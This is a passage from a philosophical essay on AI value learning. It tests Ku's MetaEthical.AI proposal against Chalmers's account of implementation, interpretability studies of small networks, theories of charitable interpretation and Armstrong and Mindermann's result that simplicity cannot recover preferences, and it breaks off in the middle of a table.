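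Chalmers solves this by requiring states to have internal structure. In his combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components that can vary separately, and the rules specify how each component's next value depends on the others. To implement one, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and the strong conditionals must hold for every combination of values.

The tape now fails because a single tape can't have one region for the belief and another for the umbrella. Giving each region its own tape doesn't help. If we change the first region from "no rain" to "rain" and leave the second alone, the umbrella should come out under the algorithm. But the second region's tape records only sensor signals, so it continues as if nothing had changed. In the device with two registers, changing P does change what Q does next.

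### What Chalmers's account leaves open

Chalmers admits that some false implementations still satisfy the definition. If every region copied the contents of every other region at each step, f would again have enough information to read off any algorithm. A three-component system like this triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times larger. With as many components as a mind would need, it would outgrow the universe in a fraction of a second of brain time. Chalmers thinks a better definition should exclude such systems, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he doesn't work out the details. Ku can probably ignore the problem because she applies the test to human brains, which don't grow like this.

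The requirement of separate regions is more troublesome for her, and Chalmers suspects that it is too strict. In a computer with virtual memory, for example, the same variable can sit in different physical places at different times. Brains may pose a harder problem. If the same neurons take part in a person's belief that it is raining and in their wish to stay dry, no division of the brain into regions will separate the two. But Chalmers shows that if we drop the requirement and allow any global property of the system to count as a component, the structured automaton becomes no harder to implement than an unstructured one, and the tape and dial again count as an implementation. He thinks a weaker form of independence might be enough, but leaves open how weak it can be.

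Ku's summary states the condition for whole brain states and doesn't mention regions. If she adopts Chalmers's full account, her program may find no decision algorithm in a brain that stores beliefs and desires in the same regions. It will find far too many if she keeps only the two-route condition.

Chalmers and Ku also need different things from the account. Chalmers accepts that a brain can implement many automata at once, just as a computer can run several programs, and even allows that one piece of matter might support two minds. He grants Searle that observers choose which description to use, but insists that each description is objectively right or wrong, which is enough to show that computational descriptions aren't empty. Ku's program, however, has to return one decision algorithm for each brain. It can't select that algorithm according to an observer's purposes, because its own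 purposes are what the procedure is meant to determine.

### A chip whose algorithm we know

Research on a machine that people designed gives some idea of how hard the search would be. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, they had a complete wiring diagram of the chip's 3,510 transistors and the state of every transistor and wire at every moment. They treated three early video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

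One analysis sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type. In another, Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage, and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for just one game, but they belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that happen to matter for that game, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Together, the methods found real structure in the data but did not recover the organisation that engineering students learn, in which the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

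Ku could say that her program wouldn't use these methods. It would test every possible algorithm against the complete causal model, and nothing in the study suggests that the fetch-and-decode cycle would fail that test. The study does count against the scaled-down version she expects a real AI to use, which would have to guess at the algorithm from ordinary data. The chip also illustrates Chalmers's point about multiple descriptions. While someone plays Donkey Kong, the chip is adding numbers, cycling through instructions and running a game, and a program meant to find *the* algorithm would need a criterion for choosing among these descriptions.

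### Counting the algorithms in small networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what algorithms trained neural networks have learned, face Ku's problem in a form they can experiment on. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. One of these criteria, which they call consistency, is essentially Ku's condition. It requires that running the network and then interpreting the result always agree with interpreting first and then running the algorithm.

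The networks were small enough to search very thoroughly. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute this using different intermediate steps. One checks whether at least one input is true and then whether both are. Another checks for the first input without the second and for the second without the first.

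Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, parts of the network that do the whole task on their own, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, replaced the activity of some neurons with what it would have been on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. After they discarded mappings contained in broader ones, there were still 159 that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

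This second test resembles Chalmers's strong conditionals, since it depends on what the network would do in combinations of states that ordinary inputs don't produce. His requirements may rule out rocks and watches, but they evidently don't pick out a single algorithm for a system that really does compute something. And Ku cares about the intermediate steps. Two algorithms can both match everything a person does now but differ in which internal states count as beliefs and which count as standards for revising values, and then they may give different results when the program extrapolates.

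As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one in the algorithm-first search. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

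Some of this ambiguity may come from the simplicity of the tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network of fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly after four gates. A brain does many things with the same neurons, so it might have fewer possible explanations than a network that computes one gate. Many of the circuits also leave out much of the network, while Ku wants an algorithm that explains as much of the brain as possible. Still, even the most constrained of these networks usually had many explanations, and the networks' states are far simpler than a belief.

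### When the mapping does the work

All these mappings assign neurons to the steps of an algorithm fairly directly. Chalmers's other question was what happens when we relax the link between components and physical regions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer. It studies causal abstraction, a formal account of when a simple algorithm describes a network. This account also requires interventions on the algorithm and the network to have matching effects.

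The strictest version is much like Chalmers's, with a separate set of neurons for each variable in the algorithm. But networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually first apply an "alignment map", which re-describes the activity of a whole layer in new coordinates without losing information. They then look for the algorithm's variables in those coordinates. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which form each new coordinate by adding up the old ones with fixed weights, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction.

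Sutter and colleagues prove that without it, any network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for that task, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important are that different inputs produce different activity in every layer, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's steps. The first assumption plays the same role as the tape in Chalmers's argument. If a layer's activity still determines the input, a complicated enough map can compute from it what any algorithm would be doing at that point, so the network only has to preserve the input.

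The proof covers only interventions that set variables to values some input could produce, while Chalmers's conditionals cover every combination of values. It also applies only to networks without feedback loops, and brains have many such loops. Finally, it shows that a perfect map exists, but finding one could require complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm.

However, the experiments suggest that people can find such maps. In one, a small network was given two pairs of items and had to determine whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the fit to an algorithm that first checks each pair became much worse in the third layer, which might suggest that this layer no longer holds the results of the two checks. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in all layers. Under the most complex map, even an untrained network with random weights responded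 to interventions as the algorithm predicted more than 80% of the time.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read a sentence in which two friends find something and one gives it to the other, and had to name the friend who receives it. The algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks one. Only the larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. A random model hasn't learned anything about names or giving, so the alignment must come mostly from the map. The researchers measured the alignment on sentences they had held back, so the maps hadn't simply memorised the training examples.

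One exception was an algorithm in the task with pairs that copies the first item and then does everything else in a single step. It stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small, since the network seemed to contain the necessary information. If they are right, limited computing power keeps researchers from finding some spurious readings, but Ku's program would find them all because she assumes it has unlimited computation.

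Some of the results are encouraging for Ku. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect fit, and by the end even a linear one came close. The trained model therefore differs from the random one in how complex a map it needs. This revives the idea that some ways of grouping physical states are more natural than others, which Chalmers had set aside because he lacked an objective way to draw the line. One could draw it by measuring the complexity of each map and preferring interpretations that need only simple ones. But a more complex map usually fits better, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a better fit is worth. Ku's program has to make a similar trade-off for every brain, and it relies on further criteria, such as compression and charity.

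## Choosing among the algorithms that fit

Many decision algorithms can meet the implementation condition for one brain, so Ku needs a way to rank them. Her *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists four criteria. The best algorithm compresses the brain's causal transition function well, has coherent degrees of belief, is instrumentally rational, and is "ambitious", meaning that it explains as much as possible. Ku says she combines Chalmers's account of implementation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". She also appeals to charity, the rule of preferring interpretations on which a person is coherent and rational, associated mainly with Donald Davidson and David Lewis.

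### Patterns and charity

Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For example, we can predict a chess computer's moves much more easily by assuming that it will find a good move than by tracing its circuits. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict in this way really has beliefs and desires.

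This can make beliefs sound like useful fictions. Dennett's answer, in "Real Patterns" (1991), relies on compression. Suppose a printer produces a bar code with a few dots in the wrong colour. We could describe the page dot by dot, but describing the bar code and listing the errors would usually take much less space. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if a shorter description of this kind exists, whether or not anyone can find it. Beliefs and desires are such patterns in people's behaviour, and lapses of rationality are like the misprinted dots.

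Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) starts with an interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language. The interpreter can't tell what the words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, and can't find out what the speaker believes without understanding the words. Davidson solves this by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. If we can't interpret a creature this way, he argues, we have no reason to think it has beliefs at all, so the assumption isn't a matter of generosity. Ku makes a similar argument against people who deny that consciousness exists. If we can interpret what someone says either as almost always false or as often true, she thinks we need a compelling reason to choose the first interpretation.

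Lewis's paper of the same name (1974) sets a problem much closer to Ku's. He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, so that his actions have the highest expected utility according to those beliefs and desires. He also requires Karl to believe and desire roughly what he ought to, given the life he has led. Ku's list has a counterpart to the first requirement, but it doesn't require people to want what they ought to want. She could hardly add this, since the program is supposed to discover what people ought to value.

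### What each criterion rewards

Compression rewards a short account of how the brain moves from state to state. Listing the transition function in full would take an absurd number of bits. An interpreter can save space by stating a decision algorithm D, the implementation function f, and whatever D and f leave out. One could then score each candidate by its total length:

total = length of D + length of f + length of the remaining details

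A fair count has to include f. Otherwise it would miss any computation done by the translation, and a complicated translation can do all of it, as happened with the untrained language models that Sutter and colleagues tested. The shortest possible total is a Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed exactly, so a practical score would be an approximation. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes compressing the brain's "behavior" instead of its transition function. If that meant only outward behaviour, the criterion would ignore how a person reaches a decision, so the transition function is the better target.

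Probabilistic coherence rules out readings on which a person's degrees of belief contradict each other. If Ana has a 0.8 degree of belief that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't, she should be willing to pay 80p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains and 40p for a bet that pays £1 if it doesn't. Together the bets would cost her £1.20 and pay exactly £1, so she would lose 20p whatever the weather. The size of this guaranteed loss is one possible score. Ku also requires the degrees of belief to cohere with the person's own causal models. If dark clouds nearly always bring rain in Ana's model, a reading on which she sees dark clouds and expects sunshine scores badly.

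The instrumental rationality criterion favors algorithms on which people act in line with their beliefs and desires. If Ana leaves her umbrella at home, an algorithm on which she expects rain and hates getting wet does worse. A natural score is the expected utility she loses by not taking the best option. Calculating it requires knowing how she ranks gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes. Ku's utility functions originally ranked only outcomes, but she agreed that they should cover gambles too after a commenter raised the problem.

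She applies the same test to higher-order utility functions. A reading that gives Ana her rule about unexamined preferences scores well if she follows the rule and badly if she constantly ignores it. This could bias the program toward weaker rules. If Ana often breaks her rule, the program can make her look more rational by attributing a weaker one to her, such as giving up unexamined preferences when it is convenient. The weaker rule would then guide the extrapolation of her values.

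Without the ambition criterion, an algorithm could be chosen because it covers very little. For example, an algorithm that described only how Ana blinks when something flies at her face could be short, coherent and perfectly rational. One could score ambition by the share of the brain's transitions that the algorithm accounts for. But the brain also regulates breathing according to the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, and a very ambitious algorithm would count this as a preference about blood chemistry, which Ana might not recognize as one of her values.

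### Ben and his umbrella

A small example shows how the criteria can conflict. Ben checks the forecast and decides whether to carry an umbrella. If it rains and he doesn't have one, the rain ruins his clothes, which cost £10, £20, £30 or £40. The table shows his choice in 32 situations, with U for taking the umbrella and a dash for leaving it.

| Clothes | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
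|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| £20 | – | – | – | – | – | U | U | U |
| £30 | – | – | – | U | U | U | U | U |
| £40 | – | – | U | U | – | U | U | U |

A lookup table needs one bit for each situation, or 32 bits. In a shorter description, Ben believes the forecast, wants to protect his clothes, and finds carrying an umbrella as bad as losing £11. He takes it when his expected loss, the chance of rain times the price of the clothes, is more than £11. This explains every choice except one. When he wears his £40 suit and the chance of rain is 50%, his expected loss is £20, but he leaves the umbrella at home.

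Suppose our language already has a short way to say that someone weighs expected losses. We then need 5 bits to pick the £11 from the whole numbers between 0 and 31, 2 bits to say how many exceptions there are, and 5 bits to say which of the 32 situations is the exception. That makes 12 bits, so the belief-and-desire algorithm is much shorter than the lookup table. On this reading, Ben makes a mistake with an expected cost of £9.

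But we could also say that Ben enjoys risking his best suit at even odds and values the thrill at £10, which makes his choice perfectly rational. We need another 5 bits to state how much he values the thrill, for a total of 17. We can even make the lookup table rational by giving Ben 32 separate desires, each for doing exactly what he does in one of the situations.

Now suppose we score each reading by its length plus a penalty of w bits for every irrational choice, and the lowest score wins.

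| Reading | Length in bits | Irrational choices | Score, w = 0 | Score, w = 10 | Score, w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 12 | 1 | 12 | 22 | 42 |
| Thrill | 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 32 desires | 32 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The mistake wins if w is below 5, and the thrill wins if w is above 5. If w is above 20, even the list of 32 desires beats the mistake.

All three readings predict the same behaviour, but they call for different kinds of help. If Ben is making a mistake, an AI should remind him to take his umbrella, and if he enjoys the risk, it should leave him alone. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a related distinction. Dennett divides a person into preferences and rationality to predict them better, whereas someone who takes the "preference stance" does so to find out what the preferences are. A division can therefore predict behaviour well enough for Dennett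 but still get the preferences wrong, which makes it unsuitable for Ku's purpose.

### Who sets the weights?

Ku's code has to combine the criteria by some rule, but we can't learn what w should be by examining Ben's brain. Her program would have more evidence than his choices. If he regrets leaving the umbrella at home, that seems to support the interpretation that he made a mistake. But the program also has to interpret the state we are calling regret, and with enough weight on charity it could count that state as part of what he enjoys.

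Psychologists have had a similar dispute about actual reasoning. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been a politically active student. In one version of their experiment, 85% of participants said she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some critics suggested that participants took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make their answers coherent. Some participants may have done so, but a program that gives heavy weight to coherence would tend to select explanations like this whether or not they were true.

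In the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a commenter observed that "One person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answered by appealing to the person's own higher-order standards. The program can use those standards only after it has found them, and it needs the weights to find them. Ku accepts that people's moral views often depart from what their fundamental norms imply, because of status games and other biases. The more weight her program gives to higher-order rationality, the fewer of these departures it will identify.

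Lewis doubted that interpretation could be this open. He said that if someone proved that two different solutions perfectly met all the known constraints on Karl, this would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He acknowledged that this was a statement of faith, and it applies only to perfect solutions. A simple description of a real brain is unlikely to satisfy every constraint perfectly, so Ku's program has to choose between imperfect candidates.

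Dennett accepted more indeterminacy. In "Real Patterns" he imagines two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who find different patterns in the same person's behaviour. Both predict it well, but each dismisses as noise some of what the other counts as pattern. Dennett thinks there could be cases where no deeper fact settles who is right. This is awkward for Ku, because what one interpreter treats as noise might be something the person values.

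The damage can be limited, as in Ben's case, where the mistake and the thrill explanations give him the same beliefs, wish to protect his clothes and dislike of carrying an umbrella. An AI that wasn't sure which weight to use could try many and rely on the values that appeared under all of them. It would still need some idea of which weights were reasonable, since a large enough w makes any consistent behaviour look like exactly what the person wanted.

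### The language of description

In his later paper "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis suggests another way to exclude strange preferences. He says we should attribute to people a desire for long life, rather than a desire for long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. Compression seems to give Ku this result without a theory of what people ought to want, because the strange desire takes longer to state. Similarly, the thrill took 5 more bits to state than the mistake.

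That difference depends on the language, though. Suppose a language has a standard list of four special desires, one of which is the thrill of risking one's best suit at even odds for a reward worth £10. Naming one of them takes 2 bits, so the whole description takes 9 bits and beats the mistake even when w is 0. The lookup table could also win in a language with no ready-made way to talk about weighing expected losses. If explaining that idea took 25 bits, the mistake would take 37 bits and the lookup table only 32.

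The standard reply to this worry is that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. Over a lifetime of behaviour, the 25 bits would hardly matter, and any reasonable language would favour beliefs and desires over an enormous lookup table. But a translating program might be thousands of bits long, and the mistake and the thrill differ by only five, so the choice of language could still decide which is shorter. More observations of Ben won't widen the gap, because the table already covers every situation. A theorem also shows that simplicity alone does not single out a person's values.

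Lewis's solution was that some properties are objectively more natural than others, so a good language would have short names for the more natural ones. Ku could adopt this view, but it would be a further assumption about the world, and Chalmers declined to rely on natural groupings when he answered Putnam.

### Better for whom?

In the discussion of Ku's 2021 talk, a commenter suggested that she think of preferences as part of our model of a person rather than as something in the brain. Ku suspected that this reflected a deeper doubt about whether beliefs and desires are real, and replied that, as a functionalist, she thinks they are. She added that we can attribute thoughts about external things to someone when this explains their brain's dynamics and behaviour better than attributing only thoughts about their own sensations.

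The commenter agreed but asked for whom the explanation was better. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being with perfect physical knowledge, could predict more accurately than any psychologist which button a person will press. It could also predict the microscopic state of the person's brain, about which we learn almost nothing from psychology. It would not need to mention beliefs or desires.

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett imagines a similar being, a Martian who predicts everything from physics and competes with an ordinary human. The human overhears one side of a telephone call and predicts that a car will soon pull up outside with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after an immense calculation, and can't understand how the human did it. Dennett concludes that the Martian has missed a real pattern. Ku can say that the demon misses one too, since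 a decision algorithm compresses a brain's transition function whether or not anyone needs the compression.

This shows that the pattern is there, but it doesn't explain why the program should search for it. If compression were all that mattered, the best description of a brain might concern neurons and their connections and never mention beliefs. Ku excludes that description by requiring a decision algorithm from the start. She has a good reason, which is that she wants to know what people value, but it comes from her and not from the brain. The reason for choosing particular weights would also come from us. We could choose them to match how people ordinarily interpret one another, which would make the explanation better for us.

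The commenter suggested telling the demon to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality". But the program has to interpret Ana before it can learn her standards. It could start with rough weights, find out how she attributes beliefs and desires to people, interpret her again by those standards, and repeat until the result stopped changing. The process might never settle, though, and different starting weights could lead to different accounts of Ana, each of which would justify the method that produced it.

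## Whether seeing inside the brain fixes a person's values

Ben's choices about his umbrella fitted three different accounts of what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this kind of ambiguity is much worse than the example suggests. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from how they behave. Researchers usually assume that people act optimally or make only random mistakes. But people's mistakes are often systematic, so the machine has to work out how a person goes wrong as well as what they want.

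Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three objects. The policy, π, specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The person's behaviour is then

π = p(R).

The machine has to infer the person's reward function, R, but can observe only their policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume it knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so observing more behavior can't help. They give it no information about what happens inside the person's head.

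### Every reward function fits

Suppose Leo smokes when he is stressed and doesn't when he is calm. We know exactly what he does in both situations, and we would like to know whether he wants to smoke.

The first theorem in the paper has two parts. The first says that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. The second says that if a planner can produce π at all, there is some reward function from which it does so, which is true by definition. Armstrong and Mindermann call both proofs trivial.

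Suppose Leo's reward function only has to settle which action is better in each situation. There are then four possible reward functions and four possible policies. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4^4 = 256 planners and 1,024 planner-reward pairs. For each reward function, 64 of the 256 planners produce Leo's actual behaviour. His behaviour therefore rules out three quarters of the pairs, but the remaining 256 are divided equally among the four reward functions, so someone who started with no opinion about Leo's planner has learned nothing about what he wants.

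Researchers already knew of two other reasons why behaviour doesn't determine a reward function. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change which actions are best. The second is that two reward functions can recommend the same actions in one environment and different actions in another, but watching an optimal agent in enough environments would show which one it has. Neither point helps with Leo, because we don't know that he is optimal and we have already seen what he does everywhere.

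### Three degenerate pairs

Some of the pairs that fit Leo are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three "degenerate" ones, which anyone can construct from any policy. They use the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The last row of the table shows the ordinary reading, that Leo wants not to smoke but gives in under stress.

| Pair | Stressed: smoke / refrain | Calm: smoke / refrain | Planner |
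|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Returns Leo's policy whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Ordinary | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Takes the better action when calm and the worse one when stressed |

All four pairs predict that Leo smokes when stressed and refrains when calm. If the greedy pair is right, Leo always does what he wants, and an AI should bring him cigarettes when he is stressed. If the ordinary reading is right, it should help him quit. If the anti-greedy pair is right, Leo always does what he most dislikes, and a helpful AI would take away his cigarettes when he is stressed and give them to him when he is calm. If the indifferent pair is right, he doesn't care whether he smokes.

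*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so no experiment could distinguish them, and it wouldn't matter which one we used. With preferences, the choice matters a great deal once an AI tries to maximise them. A commenter gave the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. An AI might conclude that he would rather drink less coffee but can't wake up without it. It might also conclude that he wants heroin, since he would act as if he did once he had tried it, and that he is making a mistake by not trying it.

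### How bad the ignorance could be

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 to show that there are limits to how safely an AI can act when it doesn't know what Leo wants. A plan's regret under a reward function is how much less reward it earns than the best plan would. Whatever plan the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret that any plan could have under any reward function.

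Every reward function has an opposite, in which the sign of every reward is reversed. Suppose that under the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst plans, those plans earn 10 and −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. If the AI's plan earns 4, its regret is 10 − 4 = 6. Under the opposite reward function, the same plan earns −4 and the best available plan earns 10, so the regret is 14. Whatever plan the AI chooses, the two regrets add up to 20, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. If the AI can't exclude either reward function, it can't guarantee a regret below 10.

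This is a "no free lunch" theorem, a result that no method does well without assumptions. A reviewer of the version submitted to the NeurIPS conference, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), thought that this part was easy to adapt from Everitt and colleagues, and that the main contribution was to show that simplicity doesn't help.

### Why simplicity does not help

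Scientists get around most no-free-lunch results by preferring simple explanations. The angel theory is more complicated than general relativity, so we discard it. One might hope to discard the strange accounts of Leo in the same way, by choosing the pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler pairs would favour the degenerate ones. Any pair that fits a person lets us compute their policy by applying the planner p to the reward R, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair needs only the policy and a short extra program, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. To write R_π, for example, we take the program for π and add an instruction to give 1 when an action matches its output and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner is a short loop that finds the action with the highest reward.

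This also lets us describe Ben as perfectly rational in fewer bits than listing 32 separate desires would take. The reading on which he makes one mistake already generates all his choices, so we can suppose that he values doing whatever that reading outputs. If adding this supposition takes c bits, the new reading scores better than the one with the mistake whenever c is smaller than w, the penalty for an irrational choice.

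A person's true reward function also has an opposite that is about equally simple. If (p, R) fits the person's behavior, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that reverses every reward before applying p. The two minus signs cancel, and they add almost nothing to the length of the description. Under the negated pair, Leo wants to smoke all the time, and his planner stops him when he is calm. Even if the ordinary pair were the simplest, we would need a reason other than simplicity to prefer it to its negative.

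Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable pair, one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They don't prove this, and they admit that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem. They argue that such a pair has to quantify every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to separate this distortion from each person's actual taste for chocolate.

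They also argue that complete knowledge of someone's behaviour wouldn't supply this information, because judgments of rationality vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle involving gambles, they disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These findings show that there are many reasonable pairs. They are weaker evidence that each pair is complex, because people can also disagree about a short rule.

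All of these claims depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their informal theorem is false in some languages, such as one that encodes the true pair as "0" and every other pair as an enormous string. They restrict the result to languages in which the short extra programs are in fact short, up to a constant "that we feel is intuitively low enough". The NeurIPS reviewer had asked for an upper bound on the constant, because in the submitted version the number of pairs that might be as simple as the degenerate ones grew exponentially with it. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold. The languages that break the theorem are also of little practical use, since we would need to know the true pair to design one.

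Other measures of simplicity have the same weakness. If we also count running time, the degenerate pairs are still about as simple as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but we could then treat Leo as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

### From behaviour to wiring

Ku could answer that her program works from a causal model of the whole brain rather than from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give an example in which looking inside helps.

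Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only with the other two tens, which is 1 of the 990 hands he might have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, perhaps because she wants his money, or perhaps because she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

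Suppose we can read Alice's program. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is *below* a half. Both programs call, but the first seems to belong to someone who wants money and the second to someone who wants Bob. So looking at the internals can reveal a difference that we couldn't see from behaviour alone.

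This inference relies on the names in the code. We assumed that "P_win" represents Alice's chance of winning. If it represented her chance of losing, the second program would also be trying to win money. A brain has no variable names, so anyone reading it has to supply them.

Steven Byrnes put the general question to Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*. He asked whether a complete, perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't unless one also had a function that takes the model and returns beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong answered in a follow-up, in which he separated three levels of access to an agent:

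- With black-box access, we can observe what it does in any situation.
- With white-box access, we can also follow the steps of its algorithm.
- With structured white-box access, we also know which parts of the algorithm are its beliefs, its preferences and so on.

Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and the simplest is often a sensible guess. Armstrong denies that simplicity also leads from the algorithm to the agent's values. An agent might have three modules, two of which receive observations and send signals to the third, which chooses an action. We might label the first two "beliefs" and "preferences", but we could swap the labels without changing the wiring.

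We can also move the boundaries between the modules. If we extend the action selector until it contains nearly everything, the beliefs and preferences only pass information along, and we have the indifferent planner again. If we instead extend the preferences until the selector only has to carry them out, we get the greedy planner. These divisions are shorter to describe than the natural one, because we don't have to specify where three substantial modules begin and end.

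A commenter replied that good modules usually make a description shorter, just as a program that reuses a few well-chosen parts is shorter than one full of copied code. In ice hockey, for example, the teams change ends after the first period. If our description of a game keeps each team's aim separate from its tactics, we only have to change which net the team is trying to score in. Armstrong answered that the division that shortens a description most probably won't be the one that separates preferences from everything else, but he conceded that it might be and that someone should investigate this empirically. The commenter seems right about hockey, where the aim of the game explains many of the movements, but it is less clear that a person's preferences have such a clean boundary.

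Another participant doubted that an agent must have a preferences module. Preferences might be a function of many parts of the agent, and that function might exist only in the interpreter's mind. Armstrong largely agreed, although he thought preferences might turn out to be a natural abstraction once someone had defined them well enough.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong answers a more direct challenge from a reader called Veedrac. Even if simplicity can't distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), Veedrac pointed out, it might still distinguish two physical people, one who competently pursues a good outcome and one who pursues a bad outcome and reliably fails. Armstrong replied that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation of A that we choose, not a fact about the world. Ku can't accept this, because she thinks a brain state is a preference if it plays the right role.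 Veedrac's two people could differ physically, since the second might have a representation of the bad outcome and a fault that makes every plan work against that outcome. But someone still has to explain which physical arrangement counts as a goal with a fault, and Ku's criteria are meant to do this.

### Testing the degenerate pairs against Ku's criteria

The anti-greedy pair scores poorly on the instrumental rationality criterion in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, because it implies that Leo always makes the worst available choice.

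Whether the same criterion excludes the indifferent pair depends on how the program measures rationality. If it adds up the expected utility a person loses through bad choices, someone whose utilities are all zero never loses anything. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the indifferent pair has no regret in any situation. Ambition doesn't clearly exclude the pair either, since the pair accounts for everything Leo does by putting his whole policy into the planner. Ku needs to require that choices follow from the utilities, so that different utilities would have led to different choices. This natural requirement would be easy to add if her full specification doesn't already contain it.

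The greedy pair is harder to exclude because it is perfectly rational by construction. We can test whether causal structure excludes it by building a small device that behaves like Leo. Register S is on when he is stressed, and register G keeps whatever setting it has. When S is off, the device refrains if G is on and smokes if G is off. When S is on, it does the reverse. In Leo's life so far, G has always been on.

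Here are two readings of the device. In reading A, Leo wants to refrain from smoking when G is on and to smoke when G is off, but stress makes him do the opposite of what he wants. In reading B, he always does what he wants. When G is on, he wants to smoke if stressed and refrain if calm, and when G is off, he wants the reverse.

| G | S | Device | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
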